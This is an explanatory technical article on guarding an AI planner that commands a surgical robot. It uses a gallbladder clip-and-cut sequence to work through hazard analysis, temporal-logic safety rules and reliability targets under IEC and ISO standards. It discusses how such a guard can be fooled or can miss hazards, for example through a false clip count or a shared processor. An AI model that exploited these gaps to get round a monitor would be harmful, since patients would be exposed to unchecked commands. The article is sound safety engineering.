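# Bounding the command sequences an AI planner may issue to a surgical robot

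## What a learned planner tells a surgical robot to do

A surgical robot is a set of motorised arms that hold a camera and long, thin instruments, which pass into the patient through small incisions. In hospitals today, a surgeon sits at a console near the operating table, watches the camera picture and moves two hand controls, and the arms copy the movements inside the body. The best-known surgical robot is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that it was used in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025.

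Engineers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale that mirrors the one for self-driving cars. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* gives its range as level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (complete autonomy). A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at level 0, while *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts surgical robots at level 1, where the robot assists. Under either classification, a person chooses the steps and steers the instruments through nearly all of them.

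A learned planner is a neural network, trained on recordings of people operating, that takes over choosing the robot's commands. It uses the current camera images to produce the next command, which is a single detailed instruction such as "place the second clip on the duct". Engineers don't write the rules it uses to choose commands, so they can't read those rules to predict how it will respond to an image unlike those in the recordings. This is the reason for adding a guard, a separate component between the planner and the robot that checks each command against a list of permitted moves and limits on motion and force, then lets it through or refuses it.

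### Three clips and a cut

Gallbladder removal is a convenient example because its critical part is short and has a fairly fixed order. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Two tubes connect it to the rest of the body: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. Before removing the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close both tubes with small clips and cut them. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *ImitateCholec* that surgeons perform more than 750,000 of these operations a year in the United States. They also give a precise script for the clipping and cutting, which they recorded on pig organs.

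One arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls, which stretches the duct. The other arm puts a clip at the bottom of the duct and goes back to its starting position for a new one. It puts the second clip close to the first, goes back again, and puts the third at the top. Then it goes back for scissors and cuts the duct. The cut has to fall between the second and third clips; *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robot software in generated video, makes this a condition of success. This leaves two clips on the end that stays in the patient and one on the end removed with the gallbladder. The arm then does the same on the artery. The whole sequence has 17 tasks: one grasp, three clips and a cut on each of the two tubes, and a trip back after each clip and cut.

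This is an illustration and no clinical protocol. Surgeons vary the number and type of clips, and human anatomy varies a good deal more.

### From a surgical step to a motor current

The instruction "cut the duct" passes through four layers to become the electric current that moves the blades. The top layer is the surgical step itself. The next layer is the movement that carries out the step. In the criteria of *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, the right arm brings the scissors between the two clips, draws the duct a few millimetres away and closes the blades.

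The movement consists of position setpoints, each a target for the instrument tip or a joint at one instant. Hansen and colleagues recorded this layer 30 times a second on a da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the robot that researchers can program. For each working arm, they stored the measured and target values of the tip's position and orientation, six joint positions and the jaw opening. At the lowest layer, a controller for each joint compares the measured value with the target and adjusts the motor current. More current produces more torque and ultimately more force on the tissue.

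Commands become more frequent and harder to interpret at lower layers of control. A joint target in millimetres doesn't show whether the scissors are heading for the cystic duct or for the nearby main bile duct, which the patient needs to keep. The errors a safety check can catch therefore depend on the layer where it runs.

| Layer | What a guard at this layer can refuse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
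| Surgical step | A cut before the third clip | Scissors that drift to the wrong tube during a permitted cut |
| Movement | A path that is too fast or enters a forbidden region | A well-formed path at the wrong moment |
| Position setpoint | A sudden jump, or a joint close to its limit | The purpose of the motion |
| Motor current | More torque than a fixed maximum | A gentle movement in the wrong place |

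A guard for the running example needs to work at two or more levels. At the top level, where commands are sentences such as "cut the duct", it can check the order of the steps. At a lower level, it can keep motion and force within limits during every step. If a single network turns camera images directly into setpoints, there are no sentences to check, and the guard has to infer the current step from the motion or from its own sensors.

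### SRT-H, a planner that issues sentences

The running example follows the task that Kim, Chen and colleagues gave a da Vinci Research Kit in *SRT-H* (*Science Robotics*, July 2025). The name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. The hierarchy has two levels, and each is a neural network that serves as a "policy", the field's word for anything that maps observations to actions.

The high-level policy is the planner. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the paper, it runs every three seconds on the five most recent frames from the endoscope (the surgical camera) and produces three outputs. The first is a task instruction in plain English, such as "place second clip on left tube". The second is a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", an example from the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). The third is a yes-or-no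 flag that selects which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. The low-level policy uses that instruction and images from the endoscope and small cameras on the instruments to generate roughly the next two seconds of motion.

This design's small vocabulary makes it easier to build a guard. The 17 tasks and 18 classes of corrective motion come to a few dozen sentences, which a person can write out and check one by one. The correction flag makes the guard's job harder. When the flag signals a correction, the low-level policy receives a sentence that gives a direction for a gripper but leaves out the surgical step. A guard with access to that sentence alone would lose track of whether the robot was clipping or cutting, so it needs all three of the planner's outputs.

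Both policies learned by imitation. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident performed the 17 tasks on 34 pig gallbladders. They recorded about 13,200 ordinary demonstrations and 5,200 recoveries over about 20 hours. To avoid damaging the tissue, they used clips with a disabled latch and stopped closing the scissors before they cut. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition of a task. In a recovery, the operator starts with an instrument in the wrong place and shows how to correct the error. Hansen and colleagues describe no recovery from a step out of order, such as a duct with two clips where there should be three.

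Kim and colleagues then tested the system on eight gallbladders not used in training. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without human correction. While the robot paused, people reloaded the clip applier and swapped it for the scissors, which is normally a nurse's job. A video shows the applier moving toward both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports planner accuracy of 97% for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for the corrective instruction. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less and was smoother, but took nearly 41% longer.

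This planner chooses the next step 20 times a minute, so 97 per cent accuracy is less reassuring than it would be for a choice made 17 times in an operation. If its errors were evenly spaced, which they surely aren't, it would issue a wrong next step about every hundred seconds. Most of these would do no harm, because a new instruction arrives three seconds later, before the arm has moved far. *SRT-H* relies on something like this. It argues on its project page that no robot learning system is perfect, and that it is better to build one that recovers from small, non-critical mistakes than to try to eliminate every error. That is reasonable for a missed grasp, but it does not help once a pair of scissors has closed. The planner also has to catch its own mistakes, using the same frames it used to make the decisions.

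The tests omitted several difficulties of live surgery. The tissue came from dead animals, so it did not bleed or move with breathing, although the team tried red dye in place of blood and reports that the system still performed well. The robot also did not have to find the tubes. In its training recordings, a person had already dissected the tissue to expose both tubes, a third arm held the organ still, and a clamp kept the bile in. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched, although surgeons encounter such anatomy in patients. Eight gallbladders is also a small sample for estimating a failure rate.

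### Learned surgical systems in 2026

Several groups have since moved to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot motion in one network. Nelson and colleagues pooled 780 hours of medical robot recordings from more than 50 institutions and trained one called GR00T-H. It completed a full suturing benchmark in 25% of trials, while every other model in the comparison scored zero, and it averaged 64% success across a 29-step suturing sequence on tissue outside the body. These figures show that a current model still fails often, but they do not rank GR00T-H against SRT-H, because suturing is a different task from clipping and probably a harder one. Models also make errors when choosing the next step. In *SutureBot* (2025), an earlier suturing benchmark, the high-level policy predicted the next task correctly 88.73% of the time on recorded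 data.

Yee and colleagues trained a policy on 849 recordings of appendix removal in rabbits, then let it operate on four other living rabbits with an energized electrosurgical instrument, which cuts with electric current. The policy completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a governor enforcing the joint limits stopped the arm at handover, before the policy could act, and the team completed the operation by hand.

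The policy was designed to choose its own phase of the operation, but for the live animals the surgeon set it with a key press. A separate network was supposed to estimate the phase (approach, lift, approach for the cut, cut) from the video, and because the phases come in a fixed order, its output could only move forward. In trials on a rabbit cadaver, this network reached the last phase after a median of 10.6 seconds and could not go back. In the live animals, its estimate matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of control steps. The ordering rule made the errors worse because it locked in early mistakes, with no check against the actual condition of the tissue.

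The same robot also had a simple safeguard that limited when the policy could turn on the current to the cutting instrument. The policy's signal had to pass a threshold twice in a row, the jaws had to be shut, the system had to be armed, and an operator's interlock (a mechanism that blocks an action until a stated condition holds) had to allow it. The jaws were shut in all 108 samples of cutting under the policy's control in the logs of the three operations. The surgeon was still responsible for checking what lay between the jaws and whether the earlier steps had taken place, since none of these conditions covered either.

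Other work gives the robot tasks with less at stake, such as steering the camera, where a bad angle is a nuisance that the next movement can correct. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that steered the camera through complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. Reported workload was lower than when a human assistant controlled the camera.

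The US government is funding more ambitious robots. In August 2026 its Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) named seven teams for the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme and committed up to $175.3 million over five years; Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) dates the news to 12 August. The programme mainly targets thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes a clot blocking a large blood vessel in the brain. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, only 12% of the 335,000 eligible stroke patients receive it each year. Four teams are building robots for blood vessels, a fifth is building a simulated testbed for those four, and two are working on tiny robots that operate inside the body. The teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model after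 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months.

### A dangerous command and a dangerous sequence

Some commands are dangerous no matter when the planner issues them. For example, pushing the instrument ten centimetres further in when its tip is already at the duct would injure the patient at any stage of the clipping. A guard can block this command by comparing the distance with a limit, without any record of what happened before.

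Whether "cut the duct" is safe depends on which commands came before it. It is the right command after the third clip, but before the first clip, the same command with the same parameters would spill bile into the abdomen. The order first clip, second clip, cut, third clip is also harmful, because the cut comes when nothing yet closes the gallbladder's side of the duct. Yet all four commands belong to the operation and respect every limit on speed and force, and the robot may have carried out each of them a thousand times without trouble. The result can be much worse with the artery. If the robot places three clips on the duct and then receives the command "cut the artery", it severs an artery that has no clip on it.

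So the guard has to base its decision on the state, meaning the facts about the operation and the robot at that moment, as well as on the command. In the example, the state includes how many clips each tube has and whether the robot has cut it, which alone gives 64 combinations in theory. A log of past commands is a poor substitute for those facts. Suppose the planner goes from "place the first clip" to "place the second clip" without going back for a new clip. The empty applier closes and opens on the duct without leaving a clip. The log now shows two clips where the duct has one, and after the next clip a guard that relies on the log would permit the cut with a clip missing.

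## From surgical hazards to forbidden command sequences

Anyone who knows gallbladder surgery can name a few sequences that a guard should forbid, such as cutting an artery with no clips on it. A manufacturer also has to find the less obvious ones and show a regulator how it looked for them. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, provides the process and vocabulary for this work, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) provides a method of searching for dangerous commands.

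### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

The current edition of the standard is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2025. It sets out a process for manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, lists mechanical energy among the standard's examples of hazards. Closing scissors are therefore a hazard even when they cut the right tube. The hazardous situation arises when the blades start to close on an unclipped artery. The harm is the bleeding, and the risk combines the probability of that bleeding with its severity.

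A hazard usually becomes a hazardous situation through what the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) calls a foreseeable sequence of events. Here, the robot puts three clips on the duct and the planner then issues "cut the artery". A guard can interrupt this sequence, but it cannot remove the hazard itself, the sharp scissors.

Traditional analysis can miss such a sequence because it looks for failures. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part could fail, and fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the faults behind it. Another column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) points out that harm can occur when no device has failed. In the artery example, the camera, arm and scissors all work as designed.

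In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion to ISO 14971 that gives guidance on machine learning. The final draft (ISO, 2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, though both are forms of machine learning. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the guidance's table of example hazards but calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky". The guidance probably covers a planner that picks from a fixed list of sentences, but it does not cover one built on a large language model. ISO 14971 itself applies to both.

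### STPA on "place clip" and "cut"

STPA treats accidents as failures of control, with or without a broken part. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) sets out the steps. The analyst names the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback and keeps a record of the current state, called the process model. In the running example, the planner is the controller, the arms and tissue are the process, and the camera images are the feedback.

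The analyst then takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not give it when the patient needs it.
- The controller gives it when it does harm.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Alemzadeh and colleagues also consider a command that the controller gives but the robot does not carry out. The example needs this fifth case to cover the empty applier.

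| Way of being unsafe | "Place clip" | "Cut" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A bleeding artery stays open | The operation stalls with both tubes clipped |
| Given when harmful | The clip closes the main bile duct | The blades close on the main bile duct |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The third clip arrives after the cut, and bile leaks in between | The cut comes before the third clip |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The jaws open before the clip has closed, or stay shut while the arm pulls away | The blades leave the tube half cut, or go on into the tissue behind it |
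| Given but not carried out | The applier is empty, or the clip does not latch | The blades jam, and the software records the tube as cut |

The entries differ considerably in severity. A missing cut keeps the patient under anaesthetic longer, while a cut through the main bile duct can injure the patient for life. The analyst turns a dangerous entry into a rule by negating it. For example, the scissors must never cut the duct before three clips are on it.

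The last step is to look for what could cause the planner to issue a forbidden command, because the causes determine what the guard has to check. The planner may choose "cut" too early because it has picked the wrong next step. It may also have counted three clips on a duct that has only two, in which case "cut" would be the right choice if the count were correct. A guard that uses the planner's clip count will catch the first error but miss the second.

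### Failures of surgeon-controlled robots

Such a table can be checked against past incidents, although the large collections come from robots that surgeons steered. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) studied MAUDE, a public database of suspected device problems reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They used language-processing software to extract the reports on surgical robots, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons in the United States performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures in that period. From 2007 onwards, injuries and deaths together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

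In the preprint, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) counted 1,557 malfunction reports in which broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Another 1,078 involved unintended operation, such as an instrument that moved without a command or would not open, and these included 52 injuries and two deaths. At least 118 of all the reports came from gallbladder removals.

These figures are lower bounds, because MAUDE misses many events. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, and most of the death reports contained little or no information about the cause. The named malfunction categories also describe equipment problems: broken parts, electrical arcing, lost video and system errors. If a surgeon used a working instrument at the wrong step, the event would most likely be recorded as an operator mistake. Reviewers assigned that cause to about 7% of the injuries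 and 7% of the deaths in the reports they read.

A few reports do match the table. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* quotes one from its dataset in which a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and severed an artery, and the patient died. The nearest parallel to clips is the surgical stapler. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) found misfires and failures to form a staple line among the most common complaints, which supports keeping the "not carried out" row.

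*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is more recent and covers far more operations. It includes 66,651 MAUDE reports from January 2015 to June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million procedures, with 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths reported per 100,000 procedures. The combined rate is lower than in the earlier study, but reporting practices have changed and the two teams may have counted procedures differently. Injuries were reported about 30 times as often with the da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi. Rates from one robot are evidently a poor guide to another, even when the same company makes both and surgeons control both.

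Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues applied STPA to RAVEN II, an open-source research robot that a surgeon steers from a console. Using almost 1,500 accident reports and the robot's specification, they identified three hazards: movement to the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong time; collision or mechanical stress; and a robot that stops responding. Their table of unsafe commands includes a motor command sent while the control software records the surgeon's foot pedal as up and the separate safety controller records it as down. This is the same kind of error as a wrong clip count, because one part of the system acts on a false record.

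Alemzadeh and colleagues then injected faults into the running software, covering 45 scenarios in 2,146 experiments. Most faults either had no effect or crashed the system before it could log any. In six scenarios, the arms made unintended movements that the safety mechanisms did not reliably prevent. When the team forced a constant value into the motor-current commands, both arms jumped and their cables broke. The team traced the weaknesses to missing monitors. The original specification had required the safety controller to receive feedback from the motors and brakes, but the robot they tested lacked this feedback.

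Their table lists motor and brake commands but no surgical steps. That was reasonable for RAVEN II because the surgeon decided when to cut. When a learned planner makes that decision, the analyst has to examine it too.

### From English to temporal logic

A rule in plain English is often too imprecise for a program to check, so engineers rewrite it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Checking only the final state would not be enough here, because a robot that cuts the duct after the second clip and then places the third still ends with three clips and a cut duct, just as it would if it had placed all three clips before cutting.

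Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the most widely used version, linear temporal logic. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, simple facts that are true or false in each state, such as "three clips are on the duct". Ordinary logic joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). Four operators add time:

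| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p is true now and in every later state |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or in some later state |
| X p ("next") | p is true in the next state |
| p U q ("until") | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |

The rule for the duct then reads:

`G (cutDuct → threeClipsOnDuct)`

In every state where the robot is cutting the duct, three clips must be on it. The artery needs the same formula with its own propositions. Another rule must require the blades to be between the second and third clips, because the number of clips does not show where they are.

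The formula `¬cutDuct U threeClipsOnDuct`, or "no cut until three clips are on the duct", is not equivalent, although it appears to be. It is weaker because it stops applying once the third clip is on, and would permit the cut after a clip had slipped off. It is also too strict, because the until operator requires that the third clip eventually be placed, so a surgeon who rightly abandons the operation after one clip would violate the rule.

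The temporal operator X ("next") makes it possible to detect an attempt to use an empty clip applier from the commands alone. The formula `G (placeClip → X ¬placeClip)` forbids two clip commands in a row, so the arm has to go back for a new clip in between. For this to work, the analyst has to count one state per task. If each of the SRT-H planner's three-second outputs counted as a new state, the guard would refuse a repeated instruction while the arm was still placing the first clip.

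Published formulas can also forbid more than intended. *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, gives the rule against leaving gauze in a patient as `G ¬(gauze U (suturing ∧ gauze))`. An until formula is already true in any state where its right-hand side is true, so the rule reduces to `G ¬(suturing ∧ gauze)`, which forbids all suturing while gauze is present. Unless "suturing" means only the final closure, this also forbids a stitch halfway through an operation, when the surgeon still plans to remove the gauze later. Someone who knows the surgery needs to translate each formula back into English and check whether it matches the intended rule.

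Signal temporal logic compares measured signals with thresholds and attaches a time interval to each operator. To stop the jaws from opening too soon, an engineer can write `G (startClosing → G[a,b] (grip ≥ c))`, which requires the grip to stay at c or more from a to b seconds after the jaws start to close. The manufacturer has to find a, b and c by testing real clips.

The duct rule is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, so a finite sequence of events is enough to violate it. The "not given" row of the table requires that the third clip eventually goes on (`F threeClipsOnDuct`), which can't fail at any particular moment because the clip could still be placed later. Adding a deadline, as in `F[0,T] threeClipsOnDuct`, makes the requirement checkable. But a guard that can only refuse commands can't place the clip, so if the deadline passes, a person has to take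 over.

### Rules that resist translation

The rule "do not pull too hard on inflamed tissue" has no obvious formula because it needs a numerical force limit, which depends on how inflamed the tissue is and where the instrument holds it. Gogoladze and colleagues asked 32 surgeons which of eleven events a warning system should watch for, and 81% chose excessive force, the most common choice. The team could not monitor force because the da Vinci's manufacturer does not give researchers access to the robot's sensors. Their live test instead checked whether instruments stayed in the camera's view, which 34% of the surgeons had chosen.

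The usual answer is to replace the rule with a cruder one that a guard can check. The manufacturer can fix a single limit, `G (pull ≤ c)`, with c low enough for the weakest tissue it expects, but the robot may then fail to stretch a healthy duct far enough to clip it. Alternatively, the surgeon can judge the inflammation and set a switch that selects a lower limit, so that a recorded human decision replaces the vague word. The manufacturer can also exclude severely inflamed gallbladders from the device's intended use. Any remaining danger is residual risk, and ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to show that the benefits outweigh it.

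Other rules are easy to translate into logic but depend on facts that are hard to establish. "Cut only the cystic duct or the cystic artery" can be written in one line of logic, but it protects the patient only if the cystic duct can be distinguished from the main bile duct.

### Whether the list is complete

STPA makes it easy to spot a blank entry among the 175 that come from checking each of SRT-H's 35 tasks and corrective motions for five ways of being unsafe. Telling whether an entry is finished is much harder, since each may need many different conditions. As a third Outsourced Pharma (2021) column explains, one hazardous situation can cause several harms and one harm can arise from several situations, which makes the combinations hard to manage.

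A more serious gap can lie in the model itself. Suppose the analysts model a patient with one cystic duct and one cystic artery. If a real patient's artery branches early, the robot could put three clips on one branch and cut both while satisfying every formula. The planner would have no experience of such arteries either, because its training recordings left them out. Searching the model more thoroughly would not reveal this hazard, because the model has no second branch. Methods can check the analysts' description of surgery, but none can guarantee a complete list, because none can establish that the description includes everything that matters in a patient.

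Analysts can still narrow the gap by combining sources that miss different hazards. Incident reports include events that nobody had modelled, but they come from older, surgeon-controlled machines. Fault injection revealed that RAVEN II lacked monitors its specification required. Surgeons know about anatomy that engineers may overlook, and experience seems to matter. In the survey by Gogoladze and colleagues, experts selected 6.4 events on average and trainees 5.6. With only seven experts, the difference is weak evidence, and the researchers had written the list of events themselves. The new ISO guidance offers a catalogue of questions that, as NSF notes, is explicitly not meant as a checklist.

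A guard that stores permitted moves blocks anything the analysts forgot, usually causing a delay, while one that stores forbidden sequences lets forgotten dangers through. A list of permitted moves would not have helped with the branching artery, however, because "cut the artery" was on it and the missing item was a condition. Manufacturers have to keep looking for such conditions after the robot is in use, since ISO 14971 also covers monitoring after release. Each one they find changes the rules, so they have to prove the guard correct again.

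## Functional safety standards and the reliability a guard must reach

A rule against early cuts protects a patient only if the guard enforces it, and any guard can fail because a chip burns out, a cable breaks or a programmer makes a mistake. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that sets how reliable such a protection must be and how its maker can demonstrate that reliability. Its central standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic protections across industries. Under IEC 61508, the guard performs a "safety function" because it keeps the robot in a safe state when a particular dangerous event threatens.

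### Broken parts and faulty designs

IEC 61508 separates failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from parts that wear out or break, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. Nobody can predict when one relay will fail, but the failure rate across thousands is steady enough to measure. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or instructions, and it recurs under the same conditions until someone fixes that cause. If a programmer types "two clips" where the rule needs three, every copy of the guard will permit the cut after only two.

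According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), the standard sets a maximum probability of failure for random faults and prescribes development methods against systematic ones. It treats them differently because measured failure rates make sense for random faults, such as a relay failing, but very little sense for systematic faults, such as typing errors.

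### The four safety integrity levels

The maximum probability comes in four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two definitions, and which one applies depends on how often the guard has to act. Engineers call each occasion when it has to act a demand. In the running example, a demand is a proposal to cut out of order.

| Level | Low demand (up to one a year): probability of failing on a demand | High demand (more than one a year): dangerous failures per hour |
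|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, describes low-demand SIL 3 as at most one dangerous failure per 1,000 demands. That measure suits a guard that may go unused for years, because an inspection can find a fault before the guard is needed. When demands are frequent, a broken guard is likely to be needed before an inspection finds the fault, so the relevant measure is how often the guard breaks.

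### An out-of-order cut once in 200 procedures

Suppose the planner proposes an out-of-order cut once in 200 procedures, and the manufacturer decides that at most one procedure in 1,000,000 may end in such a cut. The share of proposals that the guard may miss is then:

`(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ (1 / 200) = 1 / 5,000`

A hospital that uses the robot for 400 procedures a year gives the guard two demands a year, so the high-demand column applies. The permitted number of bad cuts is 400 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0004 a year. A year has 8,760 hours:

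`0.0004 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour`

That is about 4.6 in 100 million, inside the SIL 3 band. At a quieter hospital with 100 procedures a year, the guard would face one demand every two years, so the low-demand column would apply, where 1 in 5,000 is also SIL 3.

Both starting figures are invented. SRT-H made no out-of-order cuts in eight test runs, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about three in ten. The target of one in a million is a judgement about acceptable risk, which IEC 61508 leaves to each industry. The draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, published by the British standards body BSI, excludes the choice of SIL for sector-specific risks. If such robots performed all 750,000 gallbladder removals in the United States each year, a rate of one in a million would mean a bad cut about every 16 months.

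The calculation also assumes that nobody else catches the error. A surgeon watching the screen might stop the scissors, but the manufacturer could not rely on this without evidence that surgeons react in time.

The SIL depends on which hours are counted. Dividing by 8,760 assumes that the guard can fail at any hour of the year. If it can fail only while the robot is running, and each procedure takes two hours, the divisor falls to 800 and the result rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. The number of bad cuts per patient is the same either way. Anyone quoting a SIL for a surgical guard should therefore state which hours they used.

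The hourly limit does not depend on the planner's error rate. If the planner proposed a bad cut once in 20 procedures, the guard could miss only 1 in 50,000 of them, but the hourly limit would still be 4.6 × 10⁻⁸. The hourly measure describes a guard that breaks and stays broken. Such a guard will let through the next bad cut whenever it comes, so a worse planner only makes that happen sooner, provided the hospital then takes the robot out of service. The planner's error rate does matter for a guard that has not broken but misreads one scene in 5,000, because the guard's miss rate is multiplied by the planner's error rate.

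The allowed failure rate also has to cover more than the guard's computer. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) divides a safety function into the sensors, the logic that makes the decision and the final element that carries it out. In the example, these are whatever detects the clips, the guard's program and the circuit that holds the scissors open. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains that engineers add the parts' hourly rates of dangerous failure, and the sum has to stay within the limit. If the clip sensor accounts for 3 × 10⁻⁸, only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ remains for the other parts.

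### Why software gets a process instead of a number

Software does not wear out, but an error such as the mistyped "two clips" produces the same wrong answer whenever the inputs and internal state are the same. A spare computer running the same program repeats the error. A guard's hardware can therefore comfortably meet the 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ target while its software still permits every early cut.

For this kind of error, a higher SIL requires more demanding work and more independent reviewers. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces the standard's informal scale of rigour. For SIL 1 and 2, tests that rely on the tester's judgement can be enough. SIL 3 calls for objective acceptance criteria where they are available, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests cover. SIL 4 calls for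 the highest rigour available, including formal proof. An independent colleague can review SIL 1 software, but reviewers for SIL 3 should come from an independent department or an outside organisation.

No known formula converts this work into a failure rate. The next edition of the standard makes the separation clearer by distinguishing the required SIL from "systematic capability", the grade given to a component for how its makers guarded against design errors.

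As of October 2026, the second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) is still in force. Voting on the third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### What the medical standards require

Medical electrical equipment has its own family of standards, IEC 60601, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 exempts equipment that complies with it. The medical standards generally do not assign SILs, so a manufacturer determines the necessary reliability from its own risk analysis under ISO 14971. The manufacturer can use the arithmetic above, and probably should for a guard, but no medical standard requires it to reach SIL 3.

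IEC 60601-1, the general standard (edition 3.2, 2020), requires equipment to be single-fault safe, whereas IEC 61508 sets a failure rate. Single-fault safe means that the equipment creates no unacceptable risk when any one protection is defective or any one abnormal condition is present. For example, if the cable between the guard and the scissors breaks, the scissors must not become free to close. The rule is easy to test, one fault at a time, but it helps less with an unnoticed fault, which can persist for months until a second fault occurs. For programmable systems, the standard adds a documented development process and refers to IEC 62304 for the software.

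IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) classifies software by the harm it could contribute to. Class A software cannot lead to unacceptable risk, Class B could lead to non-serious injury, and Class C could lead to serious injury or death. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail with a probability of 1 and may count only protections outside it. The planner's record of one bad proposal in 200 procedures therefore cannot lower its class.

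An external guard can lower the planner's safety class, but only if it covers every serious hazard the planner can cause. A guard that checks only the order of steps cannot stop scissors from drifting to the main bile duct during a permitted cut. Until some other protection covers that hazard, the learned software stays in Class C, which requires a detailed design for each unit of the program. Engineers can write such a design for the guard, but they have no equivalent for millions of learned weights.

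IEC 62304 also covers segregation, which means separating software parts so that one can't disturb another. If the planner and the guard share a computer, a fault in the planner could overwrite the guard's clip count or use processor time the guard needs. The manufacturer has to identify where it relies on segregation and show that it works. The simplest solution is to run the two on separate processors. IEC committees have been working on a second edition, so the safety classes may change.

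IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) adapts the general safety rules to robotically assisted surgical equipment. Surgeons steered nearly all such equipment in 2019, so the standard probably protects better against an arm that moves without a command than against a planner that picks the wrong step.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) gives guidance on equipment with a degree of autonomy. It offers ways to describe who does what, such as dividing a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Describing the task this way shows that SRT-H removes a human check, because the machine selects "cut" where a surgeon using a da Vinci would make that choice. The document does not set a required failure rate for each degree of autonomy.

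### How factory robots differ

Industrial robotics has numerical reliability targets, which surgery lacks. *AI at work* (2021) describes two machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, as derived from IEC 61508. IEC 62061 uses the same SILs as IEC 61508, and IEC (2026) published its edition 2.2 in March. ISO 13849 uses five performance levels, from a to e, which are also bands of dangerous failures per hour. Level e covers the same band as high-demand SIL 3, so the guard in the example would need to meet level e. Part 1 of ISO 13849 dates from 2023, and ISO (2026) has a new edition of part 2 in draft.

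ISO 13849 also classifies protections by their structure. In Categories 3 and 4, no single fault may disable the safety function. This requirement is similar to the single-fault rule for medical equipment, but ISO 13849 adds a failure-rate requirement.

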